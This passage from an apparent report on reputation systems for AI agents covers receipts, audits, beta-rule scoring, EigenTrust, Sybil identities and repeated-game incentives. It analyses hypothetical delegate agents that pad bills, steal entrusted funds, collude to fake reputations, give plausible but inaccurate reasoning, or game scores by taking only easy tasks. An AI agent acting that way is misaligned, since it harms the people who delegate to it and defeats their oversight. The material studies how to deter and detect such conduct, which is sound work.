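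This works if the seller is independent of B. If the seller is the friend's firm that charges twice the going rate, its signed receipt may be genuine and accurate, but A has still overpaid. Worse, B and the seller could invent a sale. Figuera's scheme assumes at least one honest service, and it works better as the agent deals with more independent ones. Adoption is a bigger problem for now. Sellers would have to write software and manage keys to produce receipts that mostly benefit other people, and Figuera concedes that none currently has a reason to do so. A large marketplace could presumably give them one by refusing to list sellers that don't issue receipts.

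Signatures from both sides address a different dispute, in which A and B disagree about what A ordered. In Mih's exchange, A first signs the request and its terms. B's company checks them against its rules, then signs a record of the result of each check and of whether it performed the action, refused it or passed it to a human. Finally, each side acknowledges the other's statement. This makes it hard for A to deny its request or for B to deny its answer. Acknowledging a statement only confirms receipt, however, so A can acknowledge B's statement and still think it false. If either side stops halfway through, a public timestamp on the completed half shows that somebody attempted an exchange, which is weaker evidence than a complete one.

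Two-sided records can reveal private information and take time to check. If the companies publish them carelessly, a competitor may work out B's client list. Mih recommends publishing hashes in place of names and terms, but accepts that some of this risk remains. Checking a signed request also takes more computation than making one, so an attacker could overwhelm B with requests. Speed matters to ordinary users too. A Microsoft design for calls between organisations, which applies both companies' policies, allows only 200 milliseconds for the whole trust handshake.

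If a task has a repeatable answer, A can check B's work by doing the task again. If B sorts a million records, A can run the same program and compare the results, though this doubles the computing. Repeating the task works much better for calculations than for purchases. A can't buy last night's machines again at last night's prices, and a language model may give a different answer to the same question even if nobody cheated. Recomputing only the decision takes less work. Sirkkavaara (2026) proposes a receipt that ties a decision to the evidence behind it so that others can recompute it. A could confirm that the rules, applied to a $480 order and a $500 limit, give "allow", but it would still have to find out whether the $480 figure was true.

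Attested hardware gives A some evidence about B's software. A special processor measures the programs it loads and signs the measurement, so A can tell whether B is running the agreed version. As Mih observes, this establishes what software is running, but not what was requested or done. An approved agent can still choose a bad seller. B's company also needs the right processors, and every update to the model changes the measurement and requires fresh approval. Nelson's implementation was still an early prototype in June and used a software stand-in for the hardware check.

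Random audits are a cheaper way to look at things that receipts leave out. Suppose A audits each purchase with probability *q*, and an audit always exposes cheating. The chance of catching B at least once in *k* dishonest purchases is

1 − (1 − *q*)^*k*

If A audits one purchase in ten, it has about a 65 percent chance of catching a delegate that pads ten bills. At $50 an audit, this costs A an average of $5 per purchase. But if B behaves well until it can steal a large sum in a single purchase, A has only a 10 percent chance of auditing that purchase.

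The audit only works if B can't alter its records after learning which purchase A has picked to check. To prevent this, B can publish a hash of its price comparison on the night of the purchase, without revealing the comparison itself. A can ask for the original later, and if B has changed a figure, the hash won't match. B could still make up the comparison that night, but it would have to do so for every purchase, without knowing which ones A would check against the sellers' real prices.

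A could also pay an outside evaluator to test the machines. This makes the most sense when A lacks the expertise to judge the work, as with legal advice. The evaluator charges a fee and may need to see confidential material. If B's company pays the fee, the evaluator has a reason to favour B. Farley would count an outside opinion as independent only if the evaluator signed it with a key that A obtained separately and A had good reason to believe that the receipt signer didn't control the evaluator. Even then, the signed opinion doesn't refer to any particular purchase. B could attach a favourable test from January to every receipt it issues until December, so A has to check what the evaluator tested and when.

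## How is a record turned into an estimate of future conduct?

Suppose A has checked its evidence on B's last 20 purchases and found that B kept its promises in 18 of them. A could estimate a 90 percent chance that B will keep its promises in the next purchase. This method works badly for short records, because an agent whose only purchase went well would score 100 percent and rank above B.

### The beta rule

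Jøsang and Ismail (2002), in *The Beta Reputation System*, avoid this problem with a standard result from statistics. After r kept promises and s broken ones, they estimate the chance that the agent keeps the next one as

(r + 1)/(r + s + 2)

The estimate treats every agent as if it began with one kept promise and one broken one. B's record of 18 kept promises and 2 broken ones therefore gives 19/22, or about 0.86. An agent that has kept its only promise gets 2/3, and a newcomer gets 1/2. As the record grows, the two imaginary promises matter less and the estimate approaches the actual share of promises kept.

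The formula follows from assuming that B has a fixed but unknown chance of keeping each promise, and that every chance from 0 to 1 is equally likely before A has any evidence. The *beta distribution* then describes how plausible each value is given the evidence, and the formula gives the mean of that distribution.

The mean does not show how sure A should be of the estimate. A newcomer and an agent that has kept 50 promises and broken 50 both score 0.5, but A knows far more about the second agent. Cairn, the shared rating service that Chard and colleagues built, therefore reports a confidence alongside each score. The confidence is n/(n + 3) for n ratings' worth of evidence. When confidence is low, Cairn pulls the score towards 0.5. One worst-possible rating lowers a new agent's beta estimate from 0.5 to 0.33, but it lowers the agent's Cairn score only to 0.46.

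Jøsang and Ismail also allow partial credit, so machines that arrived late but worked might add 0.5 to both r and s. Larger deals can also count for more. Suppose B kept 18 promises on $5 purchases and broke two on $500 purchases. If A gives each deal one unit of weight per $100, then r is 0.9 and s is 10, and the estimate drops from 0.86 to 0.15.

The weakest part of all this is the assumption of a fixed chance, since B's software and its company's intentions can both change.

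### Forgetting

If behaviour changes, recent evidence should count for more. Jøsang and Ismail multiply the old r and s by a *forgetting factor* λ, between 0 and 1, each time a new result arrives. At λ = 1 all results count equally, and at λ = 0 only the last one counts.

*An analysis of the exponential decay principle in probabilistic trust models* (ElSalamouny, Krukow and Sassone, 2009) gives an example in which a delegate keeps five promises and then breaks one. Without forgetting, the estimate falls from 0.86 to 0.75. With λ = 0.5, it falls from 0.75 to just under 0.5. A therefore reacts much faster if the delegate is starting to decline, but overreacts if the broken promise was an isolated mistake.

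Forgetting also limits how much A can learn. The remembered evidence never adds up to more than 1/(1 − λ) dealings, which is ten dealings at λ = 0.9. A delegate that has kept a thousand promises in a row then scores 11/12, or 0.92, which is the maximum. At λ = 0.5 the maximum is 0.75. A can no longer distinguish a delegate that fails once in a hundred jobs from one that fails once in a thousand. Even a complete record provides little evidence about very rare disasters.

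Nobody has a good method for choosing λ. ElSalamouny and colleagues cite a suggestion to use 1 − 1/m, where m is roughly the number of dealings over which behaviour stays the same, but they point out that it includes no way to estimate m. A higher λ makes A slower to stop trusting a delegate that has gone bad, while a lower one lets a cheat recover sooner. Even at λ = 0.9, ten good purchases reduce an old theft to 35 percent of its original weight.

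Cairn instead discounts ratings by age, halving a rating's weight every three days. This suits web services, which can break overnight, but not occasional work. If B does one flawless job a week and only A rates it, B's confidence score peaks at about 0.29. By default, Cairn doesn't recommend agents that score below 0.3, so it would never recommend B.

### Reports from witnesses

If A has never used B, it can ask other agents. The simplest way to combine their reports is to add up the counts. Jøsang and Ismail allow this only when the reports are independent, because otherwise the same evidence could be counted twice. Adding up ratings from strangers is also easy to abuse. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) puts the cost of fabricating an agent's reputation on one public registry at as little as $0.0027.

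Jøsang and Ismail's remedy is to discount each report by the witness's own reputation. If the witness has a record of R good and S bad, and reports r kept promises and s broken ones, A counts the kept promises as

r′ = 2Rr / [(S + 2)(r + s + 2) + 2R]

and does the same for the broken ones, with s in place of r at the top. Suppose a witness W reports B's 18 and 2, and W's own record is 8 good and 2 bad. Then r′ is about 2.8 and s′ about 0.3, so A treats W's twenty dealings as roughly three of its own. Its estimate for B is 0.74, compared with 0.86 if it had seen the purchases itself. If W has no record at all, R is zero and the report counts for nothing. A thousand invented witnesses would therefore add nothing either, until somebody gave them records.

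In Jøsang and Ismail's design, W's record measures its reputation as a trading partner. But a company can deliver excellent work and still lie about a competitor. A would be safer keeping a separate record of how well W's past reports matched what A later saw, though that record would take much longer to build.

Pooling ratings without such discounts depends on most raters being honest. Chard and colleagues simulated agents that gave every peer the lowest possible rating. The system wrongly flagged almost no honest agents while these slanderers were a minority, but it flagged nearly all honest agents as the slanderers approached half of the population.

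### EigenTrust

When agent A judges agent B, it can weight each witness's report about B by that witness's own reputation, but that reputation depends on reports from other witnesses. *The EigenTrust Algorithm for Reputation Management in P2P Networks* (Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina, 2003) gives a method for solving for all the scores at once. The method was designed for file-sharing networks, where some users uploaded fake files.

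Each agent subtracts its bad dealings with another agent from its good ones and counts any negative result as zero. It then divides by the total, so that its opinions of everybody add up to 1. Without the division, a cheat could give a friend a rating of a million. The scores then go through repeated rounds of

t(new) = (1 − a)Cᵀt(old) + ap

Here t is the list of scores and C is the table of opinions. p lists the *pre-trusted* agents, which the network's designers choose in advance, and a is the share of all trust that returns to them every round. Each agent passes the rest of its trust to the agents it thinks well of.

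In an example with three agents, only A is pre-trusted, and a = 0.2. A has had three good dealings with B and one with C, so it rates B at 0.75 and C at 0.25. B rates A and C at 0.5 each. C has dealt only with B and rates it at 1.

| Round | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.44 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| 3 | 0.31 | 0.49 | 0.20 |
| Final | 0.36 | 0.40 | 0.23 |

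In round 1, B receives 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.6 from A. In round 2, it receives 0.8 × (0.75 × 0.2 + 1 × 0.2) = 0.28, because A and C now have 0.2 each to pass on. The scores rise and fall before settling. B ends with a higher score than A even though A is pre-trusted, which fits Kamvar and colleagues' finding that pre-trusted peers rarely had the highest scores in their simulations.

The final figures are shares of the available trust, so B's 0.40 does not mean that B keeps 40 percent of its promises. Three mediocre agents could produce the same table as three excellent ones. An opinion of zero may reflect either bad experience or no experience.

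The pre-trusted agents matter most when others collude. Suppose two new agents, D and E, vouch only for each other, and D has fooled B into moving a tenth of its trust from C to D. With a = 0, D and E receive some trust in every round and give none back, so they eventually hold all of it. With a = 0.2, they end up with about 14 percent.

Kamvar and colleagues found a similar effect in simulations. When 40 percent of the peers colluded, about 87 percent of downloads were fake without EigenTrust and about 10 percent with it. Colluders did better when some of them uploaded only genuine files and used their good scores to vouch for members that uploaded only fakes. The group then needed only 400 genuine uploads to spread 5,000 fake files, compared with more than 1,000 when every member uploaded both kinds. This works because EigenTrust, like Jøsang and Ismail's discount, assumes that a good supplier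 also rates others honestly.

EigenTrust also still needs some central authority, because someone must choose its pre-trusted peers. Kamvar and colleagues call these peers essential and warn that none of them may belong to a colluding group. They suggest choosing the network's designers, who have little reason to damage it. Rival companies would find it harder to agree on a list, since each would benefit from including its own partners.

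### One score for everyone, or one for each delegator

EigenTrust gives B the same score for every delegator. But A may have needs that most customers don't share, or B may treat A worse than it treats others. Kamvar and colleagues suggest combining the global score, with weight d, and A's own opinion of B, with weight 1 − d, so that A can avoid an agent that serves everyone else well but serves A badly.

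An agent that relies on its own record usually has few past dealings to judge from. In *Anduin*, Ramji, Zeng and colleagues (2026) collected records of 66.1 million payments that agents made through the x402 protocol. About half of the buyer–provider pairs had only one payment between them. Even if that payment went well, the beta rule gives a probability of only 0.67 that the next one will too.

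Anduin rates providers using payment records, starting with the buyer's own. To rate an unfamiliar provider, it looks at the providers the buyer already pays, finds their other customers, and checks whether those customers also pay the unfamiliar one. The amounts paid along each of these routes limit how much that route adds to the rating. Fake customers can therefore raise an attacker's rating only if they spend money at a provider the buyer already uses. Ramji and colleagues prove that an attacker who spends m dollars there can't push its rating above m, however many identities it creates.

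The test covered 813 buyers who went on to try a new provider. Anduin's best version ranked the provider the buyer actually chose first for up to 23.6 percent of them, compared with 3.7 percent when providers were ranked by their total number of customers. Most of that improvement comes from looking at similar buyers, because a simple count of shared customers reached 23.2 percent. Anduin is harder to cheat than the simple count. Taking first place for all 813 buyers would cost an attacker $8,259, against $358 with the simple count. But an attacker could still reach the top of the largest buyer's list for $291, or 2.3 percent of what that buyer spends.

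These tests measure how well Anduin predicts where buyers go next, not whether the buyers were satisfied. Popularity can be a poor guide to quality. Chard and colleagues had a language model rate comments by 5,000 agents on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and found almost no correlation between an agent's average rating and the upvotes it received.

### Three kinds of record

All of these formulas depend on counts taken from a record. Tomašev and colleagues describe three ways to implement reputation, which differ in what they record.

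One is a *ledger* that nobody can rewrite. Every completed task adds an entry recording the result, the resources used, and whether the agent met its deadline and stayed within its constraints. This gives A the counts it needs for the beta rule. But an agent can inflate its score by accepting only simple, low-risk tasks. Weighting tasks by price helps only if harder tasks also cost more.

In a *web of trust*, other agents and organisations sign credentials for particular skills, and a delegate presents a portfolio of these credentials instead of a single score. A could search for an agent that holds a credential for legal translation, signed by an industry body A respects. A still has to judge the issuers, just as it has to judge witnesses, but there should be far fewer issuers than delegates.

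The last approach scores *behaviour during the task*, such as how clearly the agent explained its reasoning and whether it followed safety procedures. This could expose a delegate that got a good result recklessly. But Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge elsewhere in their paper that a model's written reasoning doesn't always match what happens inside it, so a delegate could earn a high score for plausible but inaccurate explanations.

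### Skill at one task and skill at another

B may be good at buying computing power but bad at checking contracts. *AgentReputation* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) therefore proposes giving each agent a separate *reputation card* for each kind of work. Each entry also records how the result was verified. The paper ranks verification methods by strength, placing running tests above automated code analysis, and a review in which experts try to break the work above both.

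In one example, a client needs a security audit of software that handles $10 million. One candidate has completed 500 debugging tasks with a 92 percent success rate, according to automated tests, and ten security audits that only automated scanners checked. A newer candidate has completed 50 debugging tasks with a success rate of 88 percent and 30 security audits with a rate of 85 percent, and expert reviewers checked those audits by hand.

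If all of an agent's work goes into one record, the beta rule favours the veteran. Its debugging alone gives it a score of 0.92, while all of the newer agent's work gives that agent 0.86. If the client counts only audits that experts reviewed, the newer agent scores 0.83 and the veteran scores 0.5, the same as a beginner. Under Chishti and colleagues' proposal, the veteran would therefore be turned away or asked for a larger stake.

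The example is persuasive, but the framework is still an untested proposal. Its strength levels only rank the kinds of evidence. Expert review ranks above a scanner, but the framework doesn't specify whether it should count twice as much or fifty times as much, and A needs that number to add the two together. Chishti and colleagues list this as an open problem.

Separate cards also make every record shorter. If B's twenty jobs fall evenly into ten categories, each card covers two jobs, and even a perfect one scores only 0.75. B's debugging record is probably still relevant when A is hiring an auditor. Competence may not carry over, but an agent that pads its bills for debugging will probably pad them for audits too. A could reasonably keep a card for each skill and a single record of honesty.

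### Newcomers without a record

The beta rule gives a newcomer a score of 0.5, so any agent that has broken more promises than it has kept can raise its score by starting over under a new identity. For example, an agent with 2 kept promises and 18 broken ones scores 0.14. Jøsang and Ismail assume that authentication prevents such resets.

EigenTrust starts newcomers at zero, which removes the reward for starting over under a new identity, but nobody would then choose a newcomer. Kamvar and colleagues therefore send 10 percent of requests to peers with a score of zero. They admit that an attacker could fill this group with thousands of new identities, cheat freely and crowd out the honest newcomers. To prevent this, they require newcomers to solve a puzzle that a computer can't, such as reading distorted text. That can hardly work in a market where every legitimate newcomer is a computer program,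 so entry would have to require a payment or proof of who runs the agent.

*Internet 3.0* (2025), a design for ranking agents across the web, uses a formula much like EigenTrust's but gives every agent a share of the trust that EigenTrust reserves for pre-trusted peers. This keeps every newcomer in the rankings, but if the shares are equal, each Sybil identity gets one too. The design also allows larger shares for newcomers with outside certification, but it then relies on the certifier to screen out Sybil identities.

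A delegator that never takes a chance on unknown agents won't learn which of them to trust. Chard and colleagues compared ways of choosing partners in their simulation, measuring detection by the F1 score, which is 1 when the system catches every liar and accuses nobody else. Choosing at random scored 1.00, and choosing in proportion to reputation scored 0.94. When agents dealt only with peers above fixed levels of reputation and confidence, F1 fell to 0.07 because nobody was collecting new evidence about the rest. Random choice catches liars by letting them cheat other agents, so choosing in proportion to reputation looks like the better compromise.

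A can also collect evidence before it risks anything. *Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons* (Mittal, 2026) proposes challenge tasks whose answers the delegator already knows. Five correct answers would raise a newcomer's estimate to 6/7, or 0.86, about the same as B's. To share the work of testing, an independent tester could run a public benchmark and sign a transcript that others can reproduce.

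Mittal shows that such tests separate good agents from bad ones only if an agent loses more than it gains by faking competence. This may well hold for skill, since an agent that can't analyse a contract will struggle to fake the right answers. Honesty is harder to test this way, because a skilled but dishonest agent passes as easily as an honest one. Chishti and colleagues list other options, including higher stakes and starting newcomers on sandboxed tasks where they can do no damage, but they don't say what the right balance is.

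### A changed agent under an old name

Hu and colleagues objected that an established agent can effectively become a newcomer without anyone noticing. If B's company switches B to a cheaper model, B keeps its score of 0.86, which was based on the old model's conduct. This can happen even if nobody intends to cheat.

Mittal proposes attaching a version number and an expiry date to every claim about an agent. An advertisement might list a reliability of 0.91 on a named benchmark for version 3.2, valid for thirty days. A new version cancels the earlier evidence, and the agent has to establish its reliability again. *Distributed General-Purpose Agent Networks* (2026) goes further and builds the agent's identity from hashes of its configuration, which may include the model's weights, the prompt template and the tool permissions. It links each version to the previous one and all versions to a responsible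 person or institution.

A new hash shows that something changed, but the change might be only a spelling correction in the prompt. If A discards the record every time the hash changes, a company that updates its agent weekly will never build a reputation, and it may put off useful security fixes to protect its score. If A keeps the whole record, the old results hide the new version's faults.

A could instead carry over part of the record. Suppose B's new version fails its first three jobs. With the full history of 18 successes and 2 failures, B scores 0.76, and with no history it scores 0.20. If A carries over a quarter of the old counts, B scores 0.55. The right fraction depends on how much B has changed, so A might keep nearly everything after a new prompt and very little after a new model.

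This requires B's company to announce the change, and sometimes it can't. A company that rents its model from an AI developer usually has no access to the weights and so can't hash them, and the developer may update the model without much notice. A then has to infer the change from results, and forgetting is very useful for this. Say B has kept 200 promises in a row when its company switches to a model that fails half the time. After 20 more jobs, the ordinary beta rule still puts B's reliability at 0.95, while with λ = 0.9 the estimate is about 0.55. If A repeats some of its challenge tasks at unpredictable times, it may notice even sooner, before many real jobs have failed.

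Several agents can also share one name at once. Ramji and colleagues note that different agents may use a single payment address as a common wallet, which mixes their histories. They suggest giving each agent its own key.

Gatta and colleagues worry about the deliberate version of this problem, in which whoever controls an agent exploits its good reputation and then returns under a new or partly reset identity. A can make that harder by keeping two records, one for B's software version and one for the company behind it. The version's record covers competence and counts for less after each update. The company's record covers whether it pays its debts, respects spending limits and announces changes. If B's company secretly installs a cheaper model and A finds out, A can record a broken promise against the company, which will still count when the next version of B arrives.

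## When does fear of losing a reputation make honesty pay?

A record of B's conduct helps A decide whether to hire B. It also deters B from cheating, but only if B's company expects to lose more from a bad record than it gains by cheating. Game theorists study this trade-off in the *repeated donation game*. In each round, agents meet in random pairs, and one agent in each pair, the donor, chooses whether to give up an amount c so that the other gains a larger amount b. Doing an honest job for a stranger is similar, since the delegator gains more from the delegate's care than the delegate gives up by taking it.

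*Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (Zhu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) analyses a version for AI agents. An agent that gives in one round receives in the next. No two agents meet twice, so they can't return a favour or punish a cheat directly, and any punishment has to come from strangers.

### The c/b condition

Suppose everyone sees every action, and all agents help until somebody refuses, then never help again. Economists call this strategy a *grim trigger*. Suppose also that a dollar in the next round is worth γ dollars now, where γ is between 0 and 1. γ may be low because an agent's owner is impatient or because the next round might not happen.

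A donor that helps pays c now, receives b in the next round, pays c in the round after that, and so on. The total value is

−c + γb − γ²c + γ³b − … = (γb − c)/(1 − γ²)

A donor that refuses saves c, but nobody ever helps it again, so its total is 0. Helping is therefore at least as good as refusing when γb ≥ c, or

γ ≥ c/b

If helping costs the donor $10 and is worth $30 to the recipient, helping is worthwhile for the donor only if γ is at least one-third. At γ = 0.9, helping is worth about $89 to the donor over time. At γ = 0.25, the donor would lose $2.67 by helping, so it refuses. If helping cost $29 and the benefit were still $30, γ would have to be at least about 0.97.

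Meeting this condition makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it. If everyone expects everyone else to refuse, helping wastes $10, so universal refusal is also an equilibrium (no agent gains by changing its behaviour alone). An agent also has to work out that its treatment of one stranger affects how other strangers will treat it. In *The Reciprocity Gradient* (Lin, Poupart and colleagues, 2026), several standard learning methods failed at this and settled on the same action for every partner.

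### A known last round

Suppose everyone knows that the game will last exactly ten rounds. In round ten, the donor has no later rounds in which its reputation matters, so it refuses. That donor will refuse whatever happens in round nine, so the round-nine donor refuses too. The same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Zhu and colleagues prove that refusing in every round is the only equilibrium without empty threats, however many rounds there are and however good the records are.

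Cooperation breaks down because the agents know when the game ends, not because the game is short. If each round has a 90 percent chance of leading to another, the game still lasts ten rounds on average, but γ is 0.9 and cooperation can survive.

This matters for AI agents because companies often retire software on a fixed date. If B's company plans to shut B down on Friday, the company has little reason to protect B's record on Thursday, and A may see only an excellent history. Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, avoid the problem by assuming that players don't know when they will leave. They also mention a model by Tadelis in which players can sell their names when they leave, which gives them a reason to protect their reputations until then. But whoever bought B's name would also get its reputation, and A would be trusting the buyer because of a record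 that another company had earned.

### Who has to see the record

How much others can see matters as much as γ does. Zhu and colleagues compare three versions of the endless game.

- **Private monitoring.** Only the donor and the recipient know what the donor did. Cooperation fails at any γ, because the donor's future partners can't react to something they never learn about.
- **Public monitoring.** Everyone sees every action. Cooperation can survive if γ ≥ c/b.
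- **Public gossip.** Only the two parties see the action, but the recipient then sends a message about it to everyone. Cooperation can again survive if γ ≥ c/b, provided that recipients tell the truth.

In the gossip version, a recipient has no reason either to lie or to tell the truth, because the help it receives depends only on what others report about its own giving. It might therefore stop reporting if reports took even a little effort to write, and a small bribe might be enough to make it lie.

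The strategy in the gossip proof also has a gap. Donors refuse to help anyone with a reported refusal, but recipients report those refusals too. A donor that punishes a cheat therefore gets a bad record itself and loses all future help. It would do better to help the cheat, so cheats have little to fear. The natural fix is to excuse refusals that punish a known cheat. Marketplaces for AI agents can avoid this problem more easily, because an agent can decline a job before accepting it. If the registry rates only accepted jobs, B can turn away a known cheat without harming its own score.

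### Punishment by contagion

Economists showed in the 1990s that a community can cooperate without any public record. Kandori's *Social Norms and Community Enforcement* (1992) gives an example in which each agent knows only its own experience. Ellison's *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Anonymous Random Matching* (1994) extends the idea to large groups whose members can't recognise one another. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or cheat. Each does better by cheating, but both do better if both cooperate than if both cheat.

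The punishment is contagious. Each member of a group cooperates until somebody cheats it, and from then on it cheats everyone it meets. Suppose one member of a group of eight cheats. Its victim starts cheating too, which makes two cheats. There may be four after the next round and eight after the round that follows. The first cheat soon has nobody left to exploit, so a member that cares enough about the future won't cheat in the first place.

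This result and the proof by Zhu and colleagues that cooperation fails under private monitoring rest on different assumptions, so they don't contradict each other. The proof assumes that other agents respond only to public information, whereas contagion works because victims respond to what happened to them in private. It also assumes that no pair ever meets twice. In a group of 100, each agent runs out of new partners after 99 rounds, so a game that never ends needs infinitely many agents. Among infinitely many agents, cheating may never spread back to the agent that started it. In Kandori's and Ellison's finite groups it does, though it takes longer in bigger groups. The number of cheats can at most double each round, so cheating needs at least 20 rounds to reach a million agents.

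Mistakes are the main weakness of contagion, because one accidental failure can set it off. Ellison shows that cooperation survives small amounts of noise, but Friedman and Resnick explain that errors must be rare relative to the size of the group. Later work by Friedman finds that the gains from cooperation vanish if the group grows while the error rate stays fixed. With 10,000 agents and one error in every thousand actions, about ten new waves of cheating would start in each round. Fudenberg and Wolitzky, in *Noise-Tolerant Community Enforcement and the Strength of Small Stakes*, study a more forgiving version. Noise and larger gains from cheating still do more damage there than between two fixed partners, so the method suits low-stakes dealings best.

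Contagion would also be a strange policy for a company. If B cheated A, A would have to start cheating innocent third parties, who could sue. A could instead stop trusting strangers altogether. This milder response might also spread, but honest agents would lose a lot of business.

### When observers disagree

Biologists have looked for better ways to tell a justified refusal to help from cheating. They found eight social norms, known as the *leading eight*, that can keep cooperation stable when reputations are public. Under all eight, an agent earns a good reputation by helping a good agent and a bad reputation by refusing to help a good agent. The norms differ in how they judge dealings with bad agents.

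*The evolution of indirect reciprocity under action and assessment generosity* explains that the classic analysis in effect assumes a central authority that updates each agent's reputation, which everyone else then adopts. This assumption is awkward for anyone who hopes that reputation will replace central authorities.

Hilbe, Schmid and colleagues (2018), in *Indirect reciprocity with private, noisy, and incomplete information*, dropped that assumption. In their simulations, 50 agents each kept their own opinions of the others. Each agent saw 90 percent of other agents' dealings and misread 5 percent of what it saw. Helping gave the recipient five times what the helper gave up. The available strategies were one of the eight norms, always helping and always refusing, and over time agents tended to copy whichever earned more.

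Most of the norms did very badly. In four of the eight simulations, agents that always refused to help made up more than 99 percent of the population on average. In another, the agents following the norm came to see everyone as bad and never helped. Followers of two other norms averaged 30 and 24 percent of the population. Only one norm, called consistent standing, did well, with 89 percent. Even so, the overall rate of cooperation rarely exceeded 65 percent.

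Small misunderstandings caused much of the damage. Suppose A wrongly believes that C is a cheat and refuses to help C. D knows that C is honest, so D thinks A is bad and refuses to help A. Anyone who still thinks well of A will then think badly of D. One mistake has damaged two reputations, and it may damage more.

Later work is more encouraging. *Evolutionary stability of cooperation by the leading eight norms in indirect reciprocity* (2023) cites a proof that simple standing, one of the four norms that nearly disappeared in the simulations, can be stable under private judgement with errors. The two findings are compatible because a norm may resist a few cheats once almost everyone follows it, yet fail to take hold among many cheats. Under simple standing, a cheat that refuses to help another cheat earns a good reputation. When a third of the population always refused, agents following the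 norm rated 31 percent of the refusers as good. *Quantitative assessment can stabilize indirect reciprocity under imperfect information* (Schmid, Ekbatani and colleagues, 2023) finds that cooperation can also survive if agents use finer scores than good and bad, because one misreading then need not change an agent's reputation from good to bad.

A marketplace can avoid much of this by recording only whether B delivered what it promised. A mistake about B then doesn't affect how others are judged, because nobody has to judge the customer's reputation to judge B's work. The drawback is that B can't defend itself by explaining that it withheld its work because the customer hadn't paid.

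### What a private memory can deter

The private memory that Windley proposes can deter cheating between regular partners, but it does little when agents deal with each other only once.

Suppose B's company makes $20 on an honest $500 job but could steal the $500 instead, for an extra $480. It values each week's profit at 99 percent of the previous week's. If A hires B every week, A's future business is worth 20 × 0.99/0.01 = $1,980 to B's company. That is more than the $480 gained by stealing, so A can deter the theft without anyone else's help by refusing to hire B again. If A hires B only once a year, A's future business is worth about $29, so A can't deter the theft by relying on its own memory alone.

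Now suppose B has 1,000 customers who each hire it once a year and all share their records. B does about 19 jobs a week, so its future profits are worth about $38,000. If one theft would drive most of those customers away, B has a strong reason to stay honest even with a customer it may never see again.

Ramji and colleagues' payment records show that one-off dealings are common among the agents that already pay each other. Private memory deters nobody in those cases, although A can still use it to decide whom to avoid next time. Agents could instead share the evidence, such as signed receipts and test results, and let each delegator judge it. This would preserve much of the independence Windley wants while giving B more to lose.

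### Newcomers and new names

So far, we have assumed that a cheat has to keep its name. Friedman and Resnick examine what happens when it can get a new one for free. They give the example of a woman who invented an eating disorder and an abusive boyfriend to gain sympathy in an online support group. When the members found out, she moved on to other groups with new stories.

In their model, players meet at random to play the prisoner's dilemma. Each earns 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both cheat. A player who cheats a cooperative partner earns 2, and the partner loses 1. Everyone can see the full history of every name. In each round, a fraction α of the players leave and the same number of newcomers arrive.

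If names are permanent, the players can sustain full cooperation by punishing anyone who cheated in the previous round. But if players can change names freely, one can cheat, earn 2, return under a new name and do it again. Other players can't tell this cheater from a real newcomer, so they have to treat newcomers worse than veterans to deter cheating.

Friedman and Resnick's solution is to make newcomers *pay their dues*. Newcomers cooperate even though veterans sometimes cheat them, so anyone who starts again under a new name loses more than they gain. Similarly, when people traded Magic cards online, the trader without a reputation had to send a card first and hope the other would send one back. An AI agent could pay its dues by working at a discount.

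The dues reduce the community's total payoff by α/(2 − α) of what full cooperation would produce. If a tenth of the players leave each round (α = 0.1), the loss is about 5 percent. Friedman and Resnick prove that no other equilibrium does noticeably better in a large population where players occasionally make mistakes. Veterans must always expect to earn enough more than newcomers to make returning under a new identity unattractive, and transferring value from newcomers to veterans is the least wasteful way to create this gap.

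By this argument, giving newcomers only small jobs is less efficient than giving them full-sized jobs at a discount, because small jobs waste value that a discount would transfer. But every deal in the model has the same stakes, so it doesn't account for B being able to steal less from a small job. A might still prefer to start B on small jobs for that reason.

An entry fee also discourages fresh starts, and the money isn't wasted if it goes to other players. However, a fee large enough to deter a rich cheat may keep out an honest newcomer with little money. For example, a student with one useful agent might be unable to pay a $1,000 fee that a well-funded fraudster could easily afford for each new agent.

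Friedman and Resnick's other suggestion is a *once-in-a-lifetime identifier*. A trusted intermediary checks each person's identity and gives them one pseudonym per marketplace. It can sign the pseudonym without seeing it, as if through an envelope lined with carbon paper. Players may still use ordinary names, but others will distrust players who do. For AI agents, the pseudonym would have to belong to a person or company, and the marketplace would need to detect shell companies. This brings back a central institution, although it only has to count identities and never has to judge conduct.

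### More to protect, more to steal

A better reputation brings an agent more business, which it could lose by cheating, but also more customer money to steal. Gatta and colleagues model both effects. The example below uses parameter values from their simulations, scaled so that an agent with a perfect record handles $10,000 per period. The values are illustrative and don't come from market data.

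| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| F | How good the agent's reputation is, from 0 to 1 | 0.9 |
| M | How much evidence supports it, from 0 to 1 | 0.4 |
| v | Money that customers entrust to the agent per period, here $10,000 × √(FM) | $6,000 |
| f | Fee per dollar for honest work | 0.06 |
| θ | Share of the money the agent can steal | 0.7 |
| κᴿ | Cost of getting back into business after a theft | $500 |
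| κˢ | Stake per dollar entrusted, which the agent forfeits if it steals | 0 to begin with |
| a | Cost per period of tying up each dollar of stake | 0.03 |
| β | Value of a dollar next period relative to a dollar now | 0.9 |

In one period, an honest agent earns fv in fees and pays aκˢv to keep its stake tied up. If it steals, it takes θv but loses its stake and pays κᴿ to start again. Theft therefore pays more in that period if (θ − κˢ)v − κᴿ > fv − aκˢv, which simplifies to

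[θ − f − κˢ(1 − a)]v > κᴿ

With no stake, this becomes 0.64v > $500, so theft pays more immediately once customers entrust the agent with about $781. The agent in the table could steal $4,200 and spend $500 on a fresh start, leaving $3,700. Honest work would bring in $360. A newcomer with F and M at 0.01 handles only $100, so it could steal $70 at most and would lose money by doing so. (The formula leaves out the cost of doing good work, which makes honesty a little less attractive.)

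A forward-looking agent also counts its future fees. If its reputation changes very slowly and the cost of good work is negligible, staying honest for ever is worth fv/(1 − β). For the agent entrusted with $6,000, this is $3,600. Theft is worth $3,754, including the little business the agent would do under its new name, so it steals. If the agent had a worse reputation and customers entrusted it with only $4,000, honesty would be worth $2,400 and theft about $2,354, so it would stay honest.

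In general, a better reputation increases the temptation when

θ > f/(1 − β)

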